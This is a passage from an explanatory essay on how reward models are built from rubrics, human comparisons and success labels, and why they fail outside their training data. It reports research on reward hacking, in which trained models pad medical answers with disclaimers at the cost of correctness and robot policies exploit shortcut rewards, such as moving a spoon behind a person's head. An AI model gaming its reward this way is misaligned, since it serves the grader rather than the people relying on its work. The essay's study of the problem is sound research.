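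Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. On HealthBench, where a model grades responses to medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained with a 1-to-10 score and no rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

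A smaller experiment on HealthBench questions shows where the gain came from:

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

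A reference answer without a rubric raised the score by about as much as a rubric without a reference answer. A reference answer would help much less in creative writing, because no reference story represents every good response to a prompt.

HealthBench also favours rubrics somewhat, because it grades answers with rubrics too. In the main experiment, the same model supplied the rewards and graded the answers. GPQA-Diamond provides better evidence because it is a multiple-choice science test with no rubric. The relative gain there was up to 7%.

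### Does a rubric only move the judgement?

One objection is that a rubric only moves the subjective judgement into the choice and weighting of criteria. Suppose a rubric for entertaining stories scores humour and surprise. Whether a funny but predictable story beats a surprising but humourless one depends on the weights. Two raters could agree on how funny and how surprising each story is and still disagree about which should win.

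Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the choice of criteria can change which model is judged better. They trained a language model on medical questions with rubric rewards and a fairly accurate judge. They then used three stronger models to compare its answers with those it gave before training. These judges picked the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they were given the rubrics, but picked the original model on 78.4% when they were not.

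The judges also rated several qualities on a seven-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were partly responsible. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer can mislead or ramble.

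This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. The judges without rubrics also applied their own unwritten standard. Their verdicts show that the rubrics left out qualities these judges cared about, but do not show which answers doctors or patients would prefer.

The main reply to the objection is that an overall score involves the same choices but hides them. A score of 7 out of 10 for a story, for example, doesn't show how the judge weighed humour against surprise. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticises existing reward models for stories because their scores don't explain why one story is better than another. With a rubric, a critic can identify the criterion responsible for a bad verdict and propose a change.

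The exact weights may also matter less than the choice of criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the full rubrics. When they kept only the essential criteria, the score fell to 34.9%. This might not hold for stories, where readers may care about some qualities much more than others.

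Developers can also revise a rubric after seeing what it rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changing rubrics and negative criteria among the approaches that can reduce reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies this to creative writing by adding written penalties during training as new faults appear. An early penalty was for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, and another, added at step 25, was for stories that run well past 2,000 words with unnecessary scenes and epilogues. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics mostly left out faults like these, and a designer would have struggled to predict them all before training.

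Another way to find criteria is to ask people for their reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, started with 12,000 comparisons in which people had explained their choice in writing. They trained a model to turn such comparisons into rubrics, then used it to help train a reward model on those comparisons and 48,000 more without explanations. On all seven benchmarks, including LitBench, the reward model did better than the alternatives they tested. LitBench's labels come from upvotes, so the reward model's score there still measures agreement with Reddit's voters. The rubrics, too, reflect the tastes of the people who wrote the explanations, so a developer still has to decide whose to collect.

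## How is a reward model learned from human comparisons and success labels?

A reward model is usually a neural network that takes a task and an attempt as input and outputs one number. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly its outputs fit a set of human judgements. Comparisons and success labels need different loss functions. Of the two usual ones, only the loss for success labels gives the model a threshold for "done".

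### Learning from comparisons

Suppose a person watches two attempts at a task, A and B, and chooses the better one. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a general method for paired comparisons. It gives each attempt a score *r* and assumes that the probability of a person preferring A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

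P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a larger lead for A gives a probability closer to 100%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

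If the person chose A, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

loss = −ln σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)).

For example, if the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The loss is 0.313 if the person chose A and 1.313 if they chose B. If they chose A, a training step raises A's score and lowers B's, which widens the gap and reduces the loss. Training on many comparisons brings the scores to values whose predicted probabilities best match people's choices.

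Disagreement between people helps determine how far apart the scores should be. If 60% of readers prefer one story to another, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 95% prefer it, the difference is about 2.9. But if everyone always agreed, the data would determine only the order, because widening the gap would always improve the fit slightly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows formally that, under this model of human choice, noisy comparisons contain information about the size of differences that is missing from noiseless ones.

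Raters also make careless mistakes, even when one attempt is obviously better. If a rater picks an attempt that the model scores 10 points below the other, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, so a few slips could distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any choice is then at least 5%, which caps the loss at about 3.

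### The undetermined constant

Adding 5 to both scores in the first example changes them from 2 and 1 to 7 and 6. The difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.731 and the loss is still 0.313. Comparisons therefore can't determine which pair of scores is right, however many are collected.

The problem is larger when the data cover many tasks. People normally compare two attempts at the same task, since it makes little sense to ask whether a cup on a shelf is better than an open drawer. The model can therefore add a different constant to the scores for each task without changing any of its predictions. If *r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*) for task *x* and attempt *y*, then *c*(*x*) cancels in every comparison. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves that a loss depending only on differences between scores never pushes all the scores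 for one prompt up or down together.

Suppose a reward model learns from one comparison on each of two tasks. Both versions of its scores below fit the comparisons equally well:

| Task | Attempt | Success? | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the shelf | Cup upright on the shelf | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Put the cup on the shelf | Cup on the floor | No | 1 | 1 |
| Open the drawer | Drawer half open | No | −1 | 7 |
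| Open the drawer | Drawer still closed | No | −2 | 6 |

In version 1, a cut-off of 1.5 separates the success from the failures. In version 2, no cut-off works, because both failed attempts at the drawer score higher than the success, the cup on the shelf. The half-open drawer won its comparison, but nothing in the training data showed that the attempt had failed.

Developers often shift all the scores by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues gave theirs a mean of zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a similar adjustment for InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that answers written by people averaged zero. Because each adjustment uses one number for all the scores, it can't correct a separate constant for each task. A score of zero also then means "average"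 or "about as good as a typical human answer", not "successful".

### When the constant matters

In a common form of language-model training, the model writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. The missing constant does little harm here, because adding 5 points to every answer to the same prompt doesn't change which answer scores highest. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that such a shift leaves the optimal policy for the prompt unchanged, but makes it meaningless to compare the difficulty of two prompts by their average reward.

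The constant can matter more for an agent that acts over many steps. Christiano and colleagues' reward model scored each step and added up the scores over a clip. If two clips each have 25 steps, an extra point per step raises both totals by 25, so the comparison between them doesn't change. But if the agent can choose when an episode ends, it gets 100 extra points by continuing for another 100 steps.

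To filter data or decide whether to retry, the developer needs a cut-off that works across tasks, and the loss doesn't guarantee one. The constants may still be informative in practice, because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt and so may learn signs of a poor answer that apply to many prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six reward models on 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each. The 30% of answers that each model scored highest had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the top 30% by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Helpfulness fell for all three models trained on comparisons, so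 even their scores contained useful information about differences between prompts.

Training on absolute ratings improved the selection further. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one small model to match people's ratings of each answer, and another to match only the differences between ratings on the same prompt. The model trained on differences was slightly better at ranking answers to one prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the answers it selected from the whole pool were worse by 0.12 points. Common benchmarks for reward models test only how well they rank answers to the same prompt, so a high score is weak evidence that a single cut-off will work for every task.

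### The better of two failures

The missing threshold also affects a common way of using a reward model, which is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If every answer is bad, this returns the least bad one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject all the answers as well as choose between them. They fix the score of "reject all" at zero, so that the probability of choosing answer *i* is

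e<sup>*R<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (1 + Σ e<sup>*R<sub>j</sub>*</sup>),

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the score of answer *i* and the sum covers all the answers on offer.

If two answers score −1 and −2, people who choose one of them still pick the first 73% of the time, as in the Bradley–Terry model. But the formula also predicts that people will reject both 67% of the time. If the scores were 4 and 3, the predicted rejection rate would be only 1%. Adding a constant to every score now changes the predictions, so the data can determine the constant, and a score above zero means that a typical annotator would rather accept the answer than reject it.

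In Rho and Lee's experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, selecting the best of 32 answers produced more than twice as many false acceptances as generating one answer. A method that used the learned threshold reduced false acceptances by 70% compared with ordinary best-of-N selection. The experiment tested one fairly simple task, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to others.

Some datasets already contain this kind of judgement. Rho and Lee point out that annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of comparisons between language-model answers, could mark both answers as invalid. The dataset's developers used that mark only to remove such pairs before training, so the reward model never learned from it.

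### Learning from success labels

A success label judges one attempt at a time. The model outputs a score *f*, and the logistic function turns it into a probability of success, *p* = σ(*f*). If *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

If an attempt scores 1, the model gives it a 73.1% probability of success. The loss is 0.313 if the annotator marked it as a success and 1.313 if they marked it as a failure. These numbers match the comparison example because a success label works like a comparison with a fixed standard whose score is zero.

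With that fixed standard, adding a constant to every score changes the loss. Adding 5 to the score raises the predicted probability of success to 99.8%. This reduces the loss on a success from 0.313 to 0.002, but raises the loss on a failure from 1.313 to 6.002. With enough labelled successes and failures for a task, the model is penalised for scores that are too high or too low overall. It learns to give a score of zero, which means a 50% probability of success, to attempts that annotators are equally likely to mark as a success or a failure.

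The developer can still choose a different cut-off. If both errors are equally harmful, 50% is best. If a false positive is four times as harmful as a false negative, the detector should output "success" only when 4(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, that is, when *p* is above 80%. This calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Guo and colleagues used an 80% cut-off to filter simulated robot trajectories.

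Balancing the training data can make these probabilities inaccurate. If only 10% of attempts succeed, a developer may repeat the successes until they make up half of the examples. Rho and Lee give a formula for this bias in their own model, and it also applies here. Balancing adds ln(0.5/0.1) − ln(0.5/0.9), or about 2.2, to every score, so an attempt with a true 10% chance of success gets an output of 50%. This has little effect when the video makes the result obvious, but it can produce many false positives when the view is poor. The developer can correct the bias by subtracting 2.2 from each score afterwards.

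A reward model can also fail to learn a threshold for success if its loss uses success labels only to form pairs. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model for robots that trains on pairs and can use success labels by ranking a successful state above a failed one. This lets developers combine tasks whose rewards have different scales. But the loss again depends only on differences between rewards, so it does not set a common threshold across tasks.

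Comparisons have an advantage over success labels when an agent rarely succeeds. If 999 of 1,000 early attempts fail, the labels contain almost no information about which failures were closer to the goal. A person can still compare two failures, which gives the agent something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than give them absolute scores. But Du and colleagues argue that many tasks have a clear goal, and that judging whether the agent reached it can then be easier than comparing attempts.

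### From Atari to robots and language models

Researchers were learning rewards from human feedback well before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used the approach to train neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. They mention TAMER, which learned a reward function from a human trainer, and several earlier methods based on rankings. Most of these worked in simple settings or relied on hand-designed features.

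Their system repeated three steps. The agent acted and learned from the current reward model, people compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and the system updated the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far. A typical comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward function is hard to write by hand. The next year, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added human demonstrations, which gave the agent examples of good play before any comparisons were available.

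*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) replaced separate comparisons with a faster way to annotate videos of real robots. An annotator moved through a video of an attempt and drew a curve from 0 to 1 that showed progress towards the goal, using the top of the scale only for frames in which the robot had achieved the goal. One annotator could label hundreds of frames per minute.

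Annotators largely agreed about which moments in a video were better, but not about the overall scale of the curve. One might give a half-finished stack of blocks 0.4 and another 0.6. Cabi and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

- The ranking loss compared two frames from the same video. If the annotator's curve was more than 0.2 higher at one frame, the reward model had to score that frame at least 0.1 higher.
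- The success loss used absolute thresholds. If the curve was above 0.85, the annotator counted the frame as successful and the model had to score it at least 0.9. If the curve was below 0.85, the score had to be at most 0.7.

Adding 5 to every score would leave the ranking loss unchanged but greatly increase the success loss on every failed frame. The reward model could therefore learn from people's more reliable relative judgements and still have a threshold for success. Once trained, it could also label old recordings from other tasks, drawn from more than 400 hours of robot experience. But it was specific to one task, so each new task needed new annotations.

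Comparisons became the standard way to train reward models for language models. To train InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs are correlated because the same answer appears in several of them. When OpenAI shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. OpenAI fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example.

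OpenAI's annotators also recorded whether an answer failed to follow the instruction, which is close to a success label, but the reward model's loss used only the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss is still the most common for such models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some recent methods also use absolute judgements. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for instance, labels for whether an answer clears two fixed standards determine both its average score and how much people's opinions of it vary.

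### Two meanings of "preference data"

"Preference data" can mean comparisons only, or almost any human judgement used to learn a reward. Cabi and colleagues use the broad sense when they call their progress curves a way to elicit preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also allows a preference dataset to contain ratings and written critiques.

Du and colleagues use "preference data" in the broad sense when they argue that reward models trained on it generalise poorly. As examples of learning from such data, they cite work on comparisons, progress curves and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Later in the paper they use a narrower sense, contrasting comparative preferences with success labels.

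The task-specific detectors were trained on success labels. For errands in a simulated house, the detector learned to predict the majority verdict on whether an attempt had succeeded. It was also trained to tell whether an instruction belonged to a video or came from a different one. For six tasks with a robot arm and gears, people labelled the successful frames in 101,789 demonstrations, and a separate classifier for each task learned to predict those labels. A frame counted as a success if its classifier's output was above 0.5.

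These tests are therefore direct evidence about detectors trained on success labels, but only indirect evidence about models trained on comparisons. The detectors had learned a threshold from labelled successes and failures, so the missing constant can't explain their errors. But neither loss directly constrains the scores of attempts that look different from the annotated ones, so a model trained by either method can fail when the task or camera changes.

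## Why does a learned reward model fail outside its training data?

A reward model can agree with nearly every annotation and still misjudge an attempt that differs from the annotated ones. The explanation has four steps:

1. People annotate a limited set of attempts, which covers few tasks, scenes and ways of failing.
2. Several different rules agree with almost all of these annotations.
3. Training settles on one of the rules. The choice depends partly on the network, the training algorithm and any earlier training.
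4. A new task, scene or behaviour produces attempts on which the rules disagree. If training settled on the wrong rule, the reward model now makes errors that earlier tests did not reveal.

Suppose a developer wants a detector for "lift the block" and collects 1,000 attempts by a robot arm. In about half, the gripper closes on the block and raises it. In the rest, the gripper misses the block and stays near the table, except in two attempts where it rises empty. People label every attempt correctly. The rule "the block is high" fits all 1,000 labels and "the gripper is high" fits 998, so a detector that learns the second rule is 99.8% accurate on these attempts.

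Later, a new policy raises an empty gripper in 30% of its attempts. The detector marks all of these as successes, and its accuracy falls to 70%, although neither the task nor the detector has changed. If the policy really lifts the block in 50% of its attempts, the detector reports a success rate of 80%.

Gripper height is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with success in the training data but does not define it. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), models a shortcut as a feature that matches the correct label with a probability that varies between environments. For gripper height, the probability is 99.8% in the first environment and 70% in the second. If this probability is the same everywhere the developer collects data, the developer cannot tell from the data that the feature is unreliable.

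*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem "reward confusion" when it occurs in a reward model. The paper compares it to a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right, so agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

### How training chooses between rules

Training can select a rule for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose a detector receives only the gripper's height *g* and the block's height *b*, and outputs the score α*g* + β*b*. In every annotated success both heights are 30 cm, and in every annotated failure both are 0. The developer trains the detector to output 30 for a success and 0 for a failure, and sets the cut-off at 15.

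Any weights with α + β = 1 fit these data perfectly, but they give different scores to an empty gripper at 30 cm: 30 if all the weight is on the gripper, 0 if it is all on the block, and 15 if the weights are equal.

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting with both weights at zero, ends at the smallest weights that fit, which are one half each. Suppose the developer instead records the gripper's height in half-centimetres, so a lift changes that input from 0 to 60. The same algorithm then ends with a weight of 0.4 on the gripper and 0.2 on the block. An empty raised gripper scores 24, so the detector passes it, even though only the units have changed. A neural network trained on camera images could plausibly rely more on the gripper in a similar way if the gripper is larger or easier to see than the block.

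The fitting rules can still agree on a new attempt. If both heights are 20 cm, they all give a score of 20, even though no annotated attempt looked like this. They disagree only when the two heights differ, and that difference was the same in every annotated attempt. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) measures this kind of gap with a coverage coefficient, which describes how well a reward model's error on the collected data reflects its error elsewhere.

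### What a low error rate guarantees

If the developer knows how much more common each kind of attempt will become, a simple bound limits the damage. Let P(*x*) be the frequency of attempt *x* in the annotated data, Q(*x*) its frequency in use, and *e*(*x*) equal 1 if the detector misjudges it and 0 otherwise. Then

new error = Σ Q(*x*)*e*(*x*) = Σ P(*x*) × [Q(*x*)/P(*x*)] × *e*(*x*) ≤ *M* × old error,

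where *M* is the largest value of Q(*x*)/P(*x*), known as the density ratio. Raised empty grippers go from 0.2% of attempts to 30%, so *M* is 150. The bound on the new error is 0.2% × 150, or 30%.

Here the bound equals the actual error, because both of the detector's mistakes were on the kind of attempt that became more common. If both mistakes had been caused by poor lighting, and poor lighting had stayed just as rare, the actual error would have stayed at about 0.2%, but the bound would still be 30%.

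The bound assumes that the correct label for any attempt stays the same, a condition known as covariate shift. It would not apply if the developer changed the task to "lift the block and hold it for five seconds", because some old successes would become failures.

*M* is also hard to estimate. With two raised empty grippers in 1,000 attempts, their true frequency could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.7%, which puts *M* between about 40 and 1,200. The problem is worse for camera images, because moving the camera can make almost every image unlike any in the training data. The ratio may then have no maximum. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly.

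A small error can also lead a developer to choose a very bad policy. Suppose policy A lifts the block in 80% of attempts and leaves the gripper down in the rest, while policy B always raises an empty gripper. The detector reports 80% success for A and 100% for B. B's true success rate is zero, so choosing it loses 80 percentage points compared with A. This shortfall is called regret. Low error on the annotated data guarantees low regret only if the data also cover what the candidate policies do. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relies on such a coverage condition to derive bounds on regret from bounds on a reward model's error.

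### Cases that the annotations never cover

If none of the annotated attempts could have contained a raised empty gripper, its old frequency is zero and the density ratio is infinite, so the bound gives no information. Zhao proves that no learning method can do better without further assumptions.

The proof compares two problems that produce the same data. Suppose two developers train detectors on the same 1,000 videos, none of which shows a raised empty gripper. One wants the robot to lift the block, and the other only wants it to raise its arm. Their success labels are identical, so the same training produces the same detector. When a new policy raises an empty gripper, the detector's output must be wrong for one of them. If this happens in 30% of attempts, the only general guarantee is that these cases add at most 30 percentage points to the error.

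The proof does not imply that every detector fails on new cases. Training may happen to produce a detector that relies more on the block's height than on the gripper's, but its accuracy on the annotated attempts isn't enough to tell whether it does.

Another bound, which Zhao takes from Ben-David and colleagues, makes the missing assumption easier to see. It adds three quantities:

- the detector's error on the old data;
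- the largest change, from old data to new, in how often two candidate rules disagree;
- the error of the best single rule on the old data plus its error on the new data.

If the only candidates are "the gripper is high" and "the block is high", they differ on 0.2% of the original attempts and 30% of the new ones. The bound is again 30% (0.2% + 29.8% + 0%). A developer can measure how often the candidates differ on new videos without labelling the videos. But the last term is zero only because "the block is high" is correct in both settings, and checking that requires labels from the new setting.

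### The role of failed examples

A detector learns to recognise success by contrast with the failures in its training data. If the gripper ends near the table in every failure, the detector can separate failures from successes by gripper height alone. More generally, according to Liang and colleagues, a success detector can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover. To reject an attempt with the wrong object or destination, it needs either examples of that mistake or a reliable way to connect the instruction to what is in the scene.

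Adding 100 labelled attempts with a raised empty gripper would lower the accuracy of "the gripper is high" from 99.8% to 90.7%. Training would then have a much stronger reason to use the block's position. But another incorrect rule could still fit all the labels:

| Failures in the training data | Rule that fits every label | Failure that this rule accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper stays low | The gripper is high | The gripper rises empty |
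| The gripper stays low or rises empty | Some block is high | The robot lifts the wrong block |
| The gripper stays low, rises empty or lifts the wrong block | The right block is high at some point | The robot drops the block before the end |

An easy way to create negative examples is to pair a video with an instruction from a different video, as Du and colleagues did for errands in a simulated house. These pairs teach the detector to use the instruction. But they may not teach it to recognise when an attempt at the right task narrowly fails, because a video of a robot opening a drawer is obviously not a video of it lifting a block. Zhao describes a similar trade-off for language models. A reward model may learn only coarse distinctions if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, but very similar answers make labels noisy and expensive.

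A success detector can also wrongly reject successes unlike those in its training data. If every annotated success shows the gripper approaching the block from above, the detector may classify a lift from the side as a failure.

An ordinary test set can miss the same cases as the training data. If a developer tests the block detector on 200 more attempts by the original policy, there is about a two-in-three chance that none shows a raised empty gripper. Liang and colleagues find that test sets of naturally occurring attempts contain few examples in which the robot moves without the intended effect, breaks a condition such as the correct destination, or achieves a result and then loses it. They therefore built separate tests for these cases from real robot videos.

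### High test accuracy, poor policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how badly a reward model can fail after passing an ordinary test. Their three simulated tasks were moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They produced attempts of varying quality by replacing some of a skilled policy's actions with random ones. They then compared every pair of attempts using the task's true reward function and trained a small neural network on the resulting preferences.

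The comparisons contained no human mistakes, and the network received all the information needed to calculate the true reward. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
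| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The poor results came from the learned reward and not from the reinforcement learning, which found behaviour that the reward model scored more highly than success. In all three tasks, the unsuccessful policy got a higher score than the successful one. For feeding, the unsuccessful policy scored 277 and the successful one 124.

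In the feeding task, the reward model relied on the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth. For example, a spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth might have a distance of +20, and one 20 cm behind it −20. Almost all the training attempts approached from the front, where a lower number means that the spoon is closer. The rule "lower is better" ranks these attempts correctly, but it gives a spoon behind the person's head a better score than one in the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

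In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin. The reward model could correctly rank a folded arm below one that reached the target. But fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy spun the arm much faster than in any annotated attempt. Removing inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speed, greatly improved the result. This did not help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant to the task and the reward model had used it wrongly.

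Test accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a reward model. In an experiment with noisy preferences, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data. In a comparison of network sizes, a larger network matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the annotated attempts, but less closely on the behaviour that appeared during reinforcement learning.

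These experiments used small networks and simple simulators, so they do not show how often current reward models fail in this way. The distribution shift came from training a policy against the reward, but a fixed reward model would make the same mistake about any robot that moved a spoon behind someone's head, whatever caused the movement.

### Are more labels enough?

More labels help with rare cases, so one could object that these failures come only from a shortage of data. If the developer labels 100,000 attempts by the original policy instead of 1,000, about 200 will show a raised empty gripper, and a flexible network could learn to treat them as failures.

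The developer could also give rare cases more weight. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) explains that multiplying each example's loss by its density ratio gives, on average, the loss in the new setting. In the original block data, the two raised empty grippers would each get a weight of 150, and the other 998 attempts a weight of about 0.7. But the result depends heavily on those two videos. The standard formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², gives about 22, so the 1,000 weighted labels are roughly as informative as 22 labels from the new setting. The developer must also know how common each case will become.

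Neither approach works when a case is completely absent from the data. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies how to choose which attempts in a fixed collection to label. It finds that if the collection omits a feature direction that the best policy uses, no choice of labels can recover it.

Tien and colleagues tested larger datasets directly. The last three columns give the success rates of policies trained on the learned reward:

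| Comparisons | Attempts compared | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 40 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 120 | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 324 | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |

More data helped a lot with feeding, but very little with reaching and scratching. The number of comparisons increased 67-fold but the number of attempts only eightfold, because each attempt appeared in many pairs. Similarly, Lee and colleagues argue that for language models, more labelled answers to the same prompts reduce random variation within those prompts, but provide no information about unseen prompts unless the model's structure connects the two.

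In a fourth task, a simulated running robot, more data did correct the reward model. With 780 comparisons it preferred the worse of two policies, and with 52,326 it preferred the better one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. (The policy trained on the corrected reward still succeeded only 33% of the time, which they attribute mainly to the reinforcement learning.)

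A hundred labels for a known weakness can therefore be more useful than thousands of labels for ordinary attempts, but the developer first has to find the weakness. Tien and colleagues tried to automate this by adding ten of the latest policy's attempts to the training data in each of 50 rounds. In this preliminary test, the reward models still produced poor policies, even though their test error was very low.

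### Is better pretraining enough?

Another objection is that a pretrained model already distinguishes grippers from blocks, so it should be less likely to confuse them. The scratching task partly supports this. The reward model had all the measurements needed to work out whether a scratch had occurred, but did not learn to combine them. When Tien and colleagues added a single input for "scratched", performance improved greatly. Pretraining could supply similar features, making the correct rule easier to learn than a shortcut.

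Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that pretraining affects which rule a reward model learns. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The versions differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each version, giving 25 at each size.

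The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points for summaries of Reddit posts and for assistant conversations. Eisenstein and colleagues then used the models to choose the best of 16 new answers to each prompt. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, at every size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

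Some of these disagreements may have been over almost equally good answers. But reward models with a different pretraining seed also scored the chosen answers significantly lower than the model that chose them did, and this gap did not disappear as the models grew. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for ten reward models built on a newer 2-billion-parameter model. Their scores for the same responses differed by more than a constant offset.

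The reward models in both studies are small by current standards, and larger ones may give scores that differ less. Even so, the results show that the scores of new answers depended partly on arbitrary features of pretraining, such as the random seed, and not only on human preferences.

Zhao writes that pretraining on broad data makes many new settings more familiar to a model, but that developers usually can't tell exactly which settings the data covered. A model may do well on a benchmark because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, then fail when the goal changes. Pretraining also can't determine what a developer counts as success, such as whether lifting a block and then dropping it is enough.

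### Comparisons and success labels

Comparisons have some limits that individual ratings don't. They leave the threshold for success undetermined, and what a model learns from them depends on which attempts are paired. Lee and colleagues compared training on individual ratings with training on differences between ratings for the same prompt. In a simulated task, individual ratings worked better when few pairs differed in the feature that mattered. Differences worked better when an irrelevant factor raised or lowered every rating for a prompt, because subtraction removes that factor. For example, an annotator's extra strictness about one task cancels out when they compare two attempts at it.

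Neither success labels nor comparisons solve the coverage problem. In the original block data, 0.2% of success labels provide evidence against using gripper height as a shortcut. If people instead compare random pairs of attempts, about 0.2% of the pairs contain one lifted block and one raised empty gripper, so this evidence is just as rare. If no attempt shows a raised empty gripper, neither format provides any.

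Eisenstein and colleagues also trained reward models on individual judgements of factual accuracy, and these models had systematic errors too. When they used the models to train a summarisation system, its summaries became too short. Combining several reward models did not prevent this, because they all made similar errors.

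## What happened when task-specific detectors met new tasks and cameras?

Tien and colleagues exposed the errors in their reward models by training policies against them. Du and colleagues ran a simpler test in 2023. They kept each detector fixed, changed the task, agent, camera or objects in view, and checked how often its outputs still matched human labels.

"Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors" compared two kinds of detector. Engineers designed and tuned the task-specific ones, which the paper calls "bespoke", separately for each setting. SuccessVQA instead fine-tunes a vision-language model called Flamingo in the same way for every setting.

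### How SuccessVQA turns videos into questions

SuccessVQA treats success detection as visual question answering, in which a model receives images and a question about them and replies in words. It makes its training examples from annotated videos in four steps:

1. People watch an attempt and mark the first frame in which the task is done, if there is one. Later frames also count as successful unless the agent undoes the task.
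2. A program cuts the video into clips of 211 frames, or about seven seconds, and keeps one frame per second. This leaves eight frames per clip, the same length as the clips in Flamingo's pretraining.
3. The program inserts the task into a fixed question, such as "Did the agent successfully place a cyan pointy object on the bed?"
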